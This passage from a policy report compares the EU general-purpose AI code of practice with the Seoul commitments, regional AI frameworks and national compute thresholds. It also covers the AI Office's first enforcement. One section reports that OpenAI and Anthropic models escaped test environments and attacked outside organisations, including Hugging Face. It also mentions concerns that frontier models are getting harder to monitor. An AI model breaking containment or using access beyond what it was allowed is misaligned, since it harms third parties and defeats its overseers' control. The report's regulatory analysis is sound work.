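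The code is stricter than commitment VII in some ways and weaker in others. At Seoul, companies promised to tell the public how they carry out the commitments, except for dangerous details and some commercial secrets. Under the code, they publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore fully satisfy the AI Office while telling the public less than it promised at Seoul. If companies keep the Seoul promise, researchers and journalists have more to gain from it than from the code.

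The absent rows concern home governments. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code includes no undertaking to consult them or share unpublished details with them, and the EU is effectively the government with a right to the documents. Of the nine companies in both schemes, only Mistral AI has its headquarters in the EU. For the other eight, seven American and one Canadian, a full report to the EU does not inform the home government. The same documents could easily serve both purposes, but the company would have to send them to its home government as well.

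The difference in the outside evaluation row could also matter a great deal. At Seoul, companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, and affirmed that both staff and outsiders would attack their models to look for weaknesses. But the Seoul text sets no standard for who the outsiders should be or what access they should get. Under the code, companies must normally find qualified independent testers and give them adequate access and time, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched properly and found nobody qualified.

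### What the code adds, and what it leaves to the company

The code's biggest addition is the AI Office's access to signatories' safety documents. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework, and each update to it, unredacted and within five business days of approval. They hand over the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted unless a national security law requires cuts. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory sends the key parts straight away.

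The code also sets deadlines for keeping the documents current. A company must update the Model Report when it has reason to doubt its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a better model will replace the current one within a month. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

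These rules partly close the loophole in the Seoul commitments that lets a company raise a threshold just before its next model reaches it. A signatory of the code can also change its risk levels, but it has to record what it changed and why, and the AI Office sees the full text. If the stated reason looks like an excuse, the AI Office can pursue the matter under Article 55.

The company still makes most of the important judgements. It defines its risk levels, chooses the size of the safety margin and decides which safeguards are good enough. Much of the code depends on the word "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That definition is sensible but won't settle many disputes. Even with the detailed list of security measures, a company may use alternatives that achieve the same aims.

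There is a good case for this, because a rule that fixed the exact tests in 2025 would already be out of date, and the companies know their models better than anyone else. But it means that the AI Office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Three civil society groups made this criticism in an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office's unredacted access is of limited use because it can't confirm that the figures are right.

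### How much was new to the companies?

Some of what the code requires was already common practice when the experts wrote it. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the third draft of the code with safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They looked for passages matching each measure under the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, and for most measures they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

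This suggests that the drafters built largely on ideas the industry had already accepted, at least on paper. It is much weaker evidence about how companies behave. A passage in a safety framework shows that a company wrote something down, but it may fall well short of the measure it is matched with. Stelling and colleagues said they were not assessing legal compliance. The final chapter also has ten commitments rather than 16, so their results are not a score against the text now in force.

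### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Eight of them also made the Seoul commitments. The others include European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias, and American business software companies such as ServiceNow and Writer. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The total is a poor measure of safety because many of the signatories do not make models with systemic risk and so do not need the safety chapter. The share of advanced-model providers that have signed is a better measure, and *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, states that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have done so.

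Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, meant to ensure they apply the code consistently. Companies that refused to sign therefore have less influence over how the code's vaguer terms are interpreted.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a post on X in July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. Its choice is useful evidence that a company can object to the EU's approach to AI in general and still accept the part that overlaps with Seoul.

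Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code includes forecasts of when a company will reach the next level of risk and surveys of whether staff feel able to speak up, and Article 55 mentions neither. A company that wanted to do only what the law requires could reasonably complain that the code goes further.

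It is a less convincing reason for refusing the safety chapter outright. Meta had already promised at Seoul to set thresholds, hold back models that exceed them and assign responsibility internally, so those parts are unlikely to have surprised it. Its objections presumably concern copyright or the stricter requirements in the crosswalk, such as compulsory outside testing and full disclosure to a regulator.

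### The AI Office starts to enforce

Companies have had to obey the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish them. Models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office spent the year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission still describes these as its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers if they are not enough.

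Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

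The AI Office is small for this job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and it has too few staff to do much else.

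### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date given by both Mätzler, who represents some of the providers, and Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, gives 29 August, but this cannot be right. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and Borak (2026) quoted a spokesman confirming the requests the same day. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the following weekend.

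Accounts also differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had received questions about copyright alone. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Her figures fit better with Borak's report of more than 30 companies for both subjects together. Virkkunen said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

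The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

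All four correspond to parts of the code's safety chapter, but on two of them, outside access and outside advice, the Seoul commitments leave the details largely to the company. For example, the Seoul text sets no minimum time for outside testing, so a company that gave testers two days with a model would not clearly have broken its commitment. Under the code, the AI Office would have reason to question those two days, because the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

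The law requires companies to supply the information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, Euractiv explained. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect or misleading information.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The system's first serious test involved two companies that had signed the whole code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during security tests and attacked three organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access instead of a simulation.

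The Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek reported that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

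Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026, or perhaps in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers. As of early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under these rules, although some outlets have described the information requests as an investigation.

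Politics may affect how far enforcement goes. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both of these companies are American. The groups behind the open letter want the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. The AI Office has reason to show early that it is willing to act, because companies will judge from its first cases how seriously to take the rest of the code, but it also has reason to choose cases it can win.

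This case is legally uncertain because the incidents happened during testing. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the rules do not apply to models still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

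The code gives the Commission some support. By signing it, both companies accepted that they should assess systemic risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. They also committed to run models in isolated environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches. But the code is voluntary and meant to explain the Act, so it cannot extend it. If a court decided that the Act does not cover a model in testing, the AI Office could not rely on the code instead. The companies' Seoul promise to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" would still stand, but no authority can enforce it.

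## What the regional frameworks ask for

The AI Office can act only against companies that put models on the European market, and most governments elsewhere have no comparable regulator. Their regional frameworks mostly give governments and businesses guidance on using AI responsibly. These frameworks place few demands on the companies that build the most capable models, so they rarely contradict the EU code, but they also do little to regulate developers that the AI Office can't act against.

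| Framework | Addressed to | What it asks for | Who follows it up | Developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide (2024) | Organisations that build or use AI, and governments | Risk assessment, human oversight, openness with users | ASEAN working group | Outside its scope |
| ASEAN generative AI guide (2025) | ASEAN policymakers | Joint work in nine areas | ASEAN working group | Risks noted for the future |
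| ASEAN AI safety network (2025) | Member states | Shared research and safeguards | Secretariat in Kuala Lumpur | No duties |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Member states and African Union bodies | National strategies, skills, data, computing power, safeguards | African Union Commission | No specific duties |
| Santiago and Montevideo declarations (2023, 2024) | Latin American and Caribbean governments | Ethical AI and regional cooperation | Ministerial meetings | No specific duties |
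| Arab League strategy and ethics charter | Member states | Common policy and ethical principles | Arab AI Council coordinates | No specific duties |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify, and the EU | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Conference of the Parties and national bodies | Each state decides how to cover companies |

### Southeast Asia

The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) is mainly for organisations that build or use AI in the region. It is voluntary and covers only "traditional AI", which sorts data or makes recommendations, such as software that screens job applicants or predicts whether a borrower will repay. The guide lists the risks of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, but leaves them for later work.

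The guide has seven principles, including fairness, transparency and human-centricity. To apply them, a company appoints a body to oversee its AI, assesses the risks of each system and decides how closely people must supervise it. A person might approve every decision, watch and step in when necessary, or let the system run alone. The company also checks its data for bias and tells people when it is using AI.

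Much of this work falls to the *deployer*, the organisation that puts a system to use. Deployers should test their systems regularly for unfair bias and correct any they find. If they bought the system, they have to work with its developer to explain it to users, but a developer that refuses to help faces no penalty.

The expanded guide on generative AI followed in January 2025. ASEAN (2025) addressed it to regional policymakers and left out recommendations for national governments. Each of its nine areas contains suggestions for ASEAN "to explore", so even a government that followed all of them would start with discussions.

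Several of the suggestions would still affect developers if ASEAN acted on them. The guide describes a "critical need" for developers to share information with the businesses that use their models, and compares this to the ingredients label on food. ASEAN could agree on a common list of what to disclose, which would resemble the duty under Article 53 of the AI Act to inform businesses that build on a model. It could also agree on shared definitions for reporting incidents, a list of preferred testing tools, and benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures. Such benchmarks would fit well with the commitment on languages that companies made at New Delhi.

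The guide covers severe risks on a single page, under the heading "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration". It mentions models that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. ASEAN judged that these risks were not yet widespread in the region and cited a broad consensus that current technology could not break free of human constraint. That view was reasonable in January 2025, but it seems harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests.

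On the same page, the ASEAN guide uses "systemic risks" for the broad effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs, threats to privacy and rising energy consumption. It puts weapons and loss of control under "frontier risks", whereas the EU code lists them as two of its four compulsory systemic risks. An official who matched the documents by term would therefore wrongly pair a company's bioweapons tests with ASEAN's passage on carbon emissions.

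ASEAN's third text, a declaration of 26 October 2025, establishes an AI safety network called ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). The network's functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that the digital ministers have since endorsed the declaration and placed the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur.

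ASEAN's AI safety network is the part of its work closest in purpose to the early summits. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), linked the network to global calls for an international network on AI safety risks and called it the first AI safety network that any region had endorsed. It is unclear whether it will have the staff to examine a frontier model, and its founders gave it no right to demand access to one.

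ASEAN can make binding rules on digital matters when its members want them. In July 2026, it reported in its *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* that it had concluded negotiations on a legally binding agreement on the digital economy. For AI safety, its members have so far chosen guidance rather than binding rules.

### Africa, Latin America and the Arab world

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is a development plan for 2025 to 2030, which the union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. It asks member states to write national AI strategies, train people, and invest in data and computing power. It also encourages them to build laws and institutions to manage risks such as discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. The strategy relies on African governments to act, with the African Union Commission coordinating, and creates no duties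 for developers outside Africa.

The emphasis makes sense for a continent that imports almost all of its most capable models. Governments at the Global AI Summit on Africa adopted a similar tone in their 2025 declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes the declaration as recognising AI's "transformative potential". But a country can follow the strategy perfectly, with good data laws and well-trained officials, and still not know what tests a foreign company ran on the model used in its hospitals.

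Latin American and Caribbean governments have worked mainly through ministerial declarations. In Santiago in October 2023, they committed to ethical AI based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and began working towards an intergovernmental council for the region. A second meeting, in Montevideo in October 2024, added a roadmap for joint work. Both declarations are promises by governments about their own policies, which they can fulfil without contacting the companies that train frontier models.

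Some of the practical cooperation since then has been on building models. Institutions from several countries have worked on Latam-GPT, an open language model coordinated by a Chilean research centre. Such projects can make AI more useful in the region and reduce its dependence on imports, but they do not give its governments more information about the imported models people already use.

The Arab League's arrangements are the loosest. Its strategy and ethics charter set common aims for member governments, but the Arab AI Council has no power to enforce them. Individual states set more detailed rules. Saudi Arabia, for example, has published AI ethics principles that emphasise safe and reliable systems (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*).

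The Arab world has AI developers, so its lack of a regional framework for them is odder than Africa's. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute promised at Seoul to share more detail with their home government, the United Arab Emirates, but made no such promise to its neighbours.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI is the only one of these regional texts that will be legally binding. It requires each party, meaning a state that has ratified it or the EU, to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These duties apply from a system's design to its retirement.

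The convention requires states to have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including testing "where appropriate" before a system's first use. People whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain and to get enough information to challenge the decision. Each state must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

The convention's requirements are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the convention must be understood as a treaty negotiated within the Council of Europe, and that this setting affected how it covers public and private bodies.

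Three parties or signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures. A developer could therefore face a full set of legal duties in one country and much lighter ones in another, even though both governments comply with the same treaty.

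The treaty has no special rules for general-purpose or frontier models. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include products built on these models, but the same articles apply to a chatbot that can explain how to make a virus and a program that allocates school places. The treaty exempts national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

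The convention's research exemption generally covers systems that are not yet available for use, but not if testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers during a test and reads personal data there could arguably meet that condition. This is close to the disputed point in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The convention gives the AI Office no new powers, but EU courts try to read EU law in line with the EU's treaties, so the convention might support a narrow reading of the AI Act's own exemption once it is in force.

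The states and the EU will follow up through a Conference of the Parties, and each must report within two years on what it has done. Each must also have an independent oversight body with enough powers and expertise. These arrangements are stronger than any summit has produced, but they concern states' performance and will affect companies only through those states' laws.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not in force yet. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The treaty database shows only the EU's, which does not count towards those three. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) still counted 21 signatures in September 2026. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed separately. Unless that changes, the three ratifications will have to come from the 15 other members that have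 signed, such as Switzerland, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

There is little time for the convention to enter into force before the Geneva summit. Because of the waiting period, the fifth ratification would have to arrive by the end of February 2027. Switzerland, the summit's host, is still discussing how it would implement and ratify the convention.

### Gaps more often than conflicts

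The earlier example of a model that could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus helps show how these frameworks relate to the EU code. The code requires the model's developer to assess that risk, justify the safeguards to the AI Office and withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable.

ASEAN's first guide does not apply because the model is generative. In its second guide, ASEAN recognises the danger and recommends further study. The African, Latin American and Arab texts leave the matter to national governments. A state that had ratified the Council of Europe convention would need some way of dealing with risks to human rights, but it could decide what to ask of the developer. No regional framework requires the developer to hold the model back or to do anything that would breach the code.

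The regional frameworks leave a gap more often than they conflict with the code, mainly because nearly all of them are addressed to governments and the one written for companies is voluntary. Governments may pass the demands on to companies, but they don't have to. The frameworks' scope explains less of the gap, since they cover more than the use of AI. ASEAN's first guide is for developers as well as deployers, its second discusses how to train and test models, and the convention covers design.

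Conflicts could appear later, when governments turn general suggestions into exact rules. For instance, ASEAN's guide stresses the protection of trade secrets, whereas the code entitles the AI Office to unredacted documents. These positions are compatible now because the guide covers what a developer tells its business customers and the public, while the code covers what the developer tells a regulator. They would conflict if an ASEAN member passed a secrecy law that stopped a local developer from sending its test results to the AI Office.

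### Where the frameworks touch

The only formal legal link between a regional framework and the AI Act is the EU's declaration under the Council of Europe convention. Under that declaration, the EU will use the Act to carry out its convention duties towards the private sector. EU countries also apply EU rules among themselves on matters the convention covers, provided they respect the convention's purpose.

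Other references are looser. For its first guide, ASEAN consulted the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and texts from UNESCO, the OECD and Singapore. In its second, it recommended following the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct where useful. The leaders at Seoul also supported that code, so both groups of governments have encouraged companies to report under it.

At the Paris summit, governments took note of the African Union's strategy and of work by the Council of Europe and the EU, and the African Union Commission was among the signatories. In September 2026, the Council of Europe held its anniversary conference on the treaty in Zurich as part of a series of events leading up to the Geneva summit. These links make it more likely that officials have read each other's documents, but they do not oblige any of them to accept a test result.

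The shared principles look more impressive. Almost all of ASEAN's seven have a counterpart in the convention:

| ASEAN principle | Nearest article of the convention |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 8, transparency and oversight |
| Fairness and equity | 10, equality and non-discrimination |
| Security and safety | 12, reliability, which can include security |
| Human-centricity | 7, human dignity and individual autonomy |
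| Privacy and data governance | 11, privacy and personal data |
| Accountability and integrity | 9, accountability and responsibility |
| Robustness and reliability | 12, reliability |

The frameworks do agree, but mostly on general principles. Natorski cites an earlier survey of AI ethics guidelines, which found that the guidelines shared five principles but differed substantially in how they interpreted and applied them. For example, two governments can both support transparency while one wants a label on a chatbot and the other wants the developer's test results. A company saves no work until both governments ask for the same document.

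Shared membership may link the regional frameworks to the summits more than shared wording does. Ten of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration come from the other four regions: Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore; Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda; Brazil and Chile; and Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Of these, only Singapore signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. These governments could carry ideas between the summits and their regions. ASEAN's second guide explicitly recommends this, and proposes using AI safety institutes in the region to "plug into international conversations". That would give the few countries with an institute a lot of influence.

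### An American model in Singapore

Singapore is a good test case because it has more AI guidance than most countries and takes part in nearly all the international AI initiatives. Suppose a bank there builds a customer chatbot on a general-purpose model from an American company that made the Seoul commitments and signed the EU code.

| Layer | What it means for the bank | What it means for the developer |
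|---|---|---|
| Singapore's laws | Binding rules on personal data and banking | Binding where its own activities fall under them |
| Singapore's AI frameworks and security guidelines | Voluntary advice on choosing, testing and securing the chatbot | Voluntary advice |
| ASEAN guides | Voluntary principles and regional policy ideas | A suggestion that it inform deployers |
| Seoul commitments | Nothing | A promise to control severe risks and share more with the US government |
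| AI Act and EU code | Nothing, unless its own business comes under the Act | Duties for the model it sells in Europe, and reports to the AI Office |
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing, as Singapore has not signed | Nothing yet, as the United States has signed but not ratified |

The bank has plenty of help with its part of the job. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency publishes guidelines on securing AI systems, with a companion guide of practical measures. Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, lets the bank run standard tests and automated attacks on the chatbot, and produces scores that managers without technical training can read. The tests might show that the chatbot invents interest rates or can be tricked into revealing a customer's details.

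It is far less likely to reveal whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon, because judging this requires specialist knowledge and access to the model without its usual safeguards. The developer may have tested for this and sent the results to the AI Office, but the code doesn't entitle the bank or the Singaporean government to see them. At Seoul the developer promised more detail to "trusted actors", which could include Singapore, but the developer decides who counts as trusted.

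Singapore still benefits from the other layers. If the developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests because the EU code requires adequate safeguards, it will probably sell the same model in Singapore. The government can also learn from the joint tests its own institute takes part in. But the developer could release a version in Asia with weaker filters, or before finishing its European paperwork, without breaking any ASEAN rule.

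Singapore is a favourable case because it has its own testing institute and toolkit. A country with neither would have the same gap on the developer's side and much less help on the deployer's side.

### Are these European rules for export?

Other regions could close the gap by adopting something like the EU code. Critics object that this would export European rules to people who had little say in them.

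They have some good evidence. Eunews reported that when the EU signed the Council of Europe convention, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen celebrated on X that the AI Act "goes global". CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the treaty's drafters as the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, the EU and 11 other countries. Five of the 11 were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. None of the 11 was African, Arab or a member of ASEAN.

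Kenya, Brazil and Singapore were left out of the drafting. Once the treaty is in force, each could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it, so the EU, as a party, could block any of them. A country that joined would have to accept the text as it stood and help pay for the meetings.

Copying EU rules could also crowd out local priorities. ASEAN wants models that work in Khmer and Javanese, and the African Union wants computing power and trained staff. A small ministry that assigned its few experts to copying the EU's reporting rules would have fewer people to work on either goal. Faveri and colleagues write that, in general, repeating existing rules makes the regulatory landscape simpler but also entrenches those rules, whether or not they were the best available.

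However, some of the evidence doesn't fit the charge that the EU exported its rules. ASEAN used the EU's ethics guidelines as one source among several, including Singapore's own framework, and it chose a voluntary guide rather than a law with fines. Its working group on AI lists the United States and China as partners alongside the EU, and also works with Microsoft and Google, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Any outside influence on ASEAN's approach therefore need not have come only from the EU. The Council of Europe convention is also much more flexible about private companies than the AI Act, as Ukraine's declaration shows, so von der Leyen's slogan exaggerated.

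The stronger reply to the critics is that shared rules give smaller states leverage. If a single country with a modest market asks OpenAI or Alibaba for a safety report, the company may delay its launch there rather than write one. Refusing is harder to justify when the company has already written the report for the EU, and a joint request from several countries would be harder still to ignore. ASEAN put the region's digital economy at more than $300 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach $2 trillion by 2030. Few developers would want to give up a market of that size to avoid sharing a report they had already written.

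Shared rules also make it harder for companies to shop around for the most lenient regulator, and Faveri and colleagues give this as one purpose of interoperability. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that because AI risks cross borders, they affect every country and cannot be contained by one country's rules.

This argument is convincing for documents and test results. A safety report on a model's ability to help with bioweapons is about as useful to Kenya as to the EU, and asking for a copy does not commit Kenya to European views on copyright or privacy. The argument is weaker for decisions about which risks matter most. A test that covers only European languages could miss the failures that worry an Indonesian regulator, and Indonesia would gain little by adopting it unchanged.

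The leverage also depends on access to companies' full safety reports. If a region copies the code's wording but companies still send those reports only to the AI Office, its governments take on the work of regulating without the information that makes it worthwhile. ASEAN could avoid this by adding a right to receive existing safety reports to its proposed list of common disclosures, without adopting the parts of European law that its members do not want.

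Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh instead prefer a global framework centred on the United Nations. Their paper, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from Chinese technology companies and the Arab ICT Organization, calls for fair representation of all countries. Such a framework would do more than any European treaty could to address the complaint about who writes the rules. But it would take years to negotiate, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, told the New Delhi summit that it rejects global governance of AI. Governments that import these models would gain less from a copy of the report that already exists in Brussels, but they could have it much sooner.

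## Which models and risks are covered, and when a risk is too high

A safety report written for the EU is useful to another government only if both sets of rules cover the same models and risks. The EU, the early summits and the newer US laws agree fairly well on the risks but less on the models, because the EU's strictest rules start at a tenth of the training compute threshold in the US and South Korean laws. The EU, California and New York all let companies decide how much risk is too much.

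### Which models count

The summits define frontier AI relative to the most advanced models. This definition can't go out of date, but it is hard to apply because nobody keeps an official list of the most advanced models, and a model that qualifies in March may no longer qualify by October if a competitor has released a better one.

Lawmakers wanted a test that a company could apply before it starts training, so they chose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and can generate language, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute was used to train it.

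The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, because such a model probably has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is almost how the summits define frontier AI. The EU therefore targets much the same models as the summits, and uses the 10^25 threshold to decide which companies must either accept the systemic-risk classification or argue against it.

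A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute or will pass it, and it may learn this before training begins. The provider may argue that its model is an exception because the model is well behind the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard changes over time. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, since the duties exist to ensure that it has them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

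The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gives the figure as 10^25, though the Commission must adjust it when technology makes this necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which looks like a misprint because the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025.

California, New York and South Korea draw their line at 10^26.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state's emergency office about risks from using their models internally.

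New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two tests and most of the same duties. The codified definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) confirm both figures. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must also file a statement of who owns them with a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

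South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations are "high-performance AI", and their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. Separate duties apply to "high-impact AI", a category that depends on what people use a system for. One system can be both, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

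The Korean figure of 10^26 operations probably stands, though there is some doubt. It comes from a decree rather than the Act itself, and Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records that the decree, as signed in January 2026, left out safety provisions that had been in the draft. But a month earlier the science ministry had said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, as Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The figure refers to the total number of operations over the whole of training. Some accounts, including the Stimson Center's, wrongly give it in operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed.

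The figures match because the Korean government looked at the American one when it chose its own. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill could stop states from requiring developers to disclose risks, undergo audits and report incidents, which would remove much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam reports in *United States* that the Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

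China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance rather than law. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It recommends grading AI systems by risk but sets no threshold for training compute.

### A worked example

A common formula gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to train a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

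Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used.

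Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

This is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than a third of the American and Korean threshold. In the last column of the table below, the developer has used a further 8 × 10^25 operations on the same model after its initial training.

| Regime | Test | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
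|---|---|---|---|
| Summits | As capable as the most advanced models | Depends on its abilities | Depends on its abilities |
| AI Act, basic duties | More than 10^23 and a suitable type of output | Yes | Yes |
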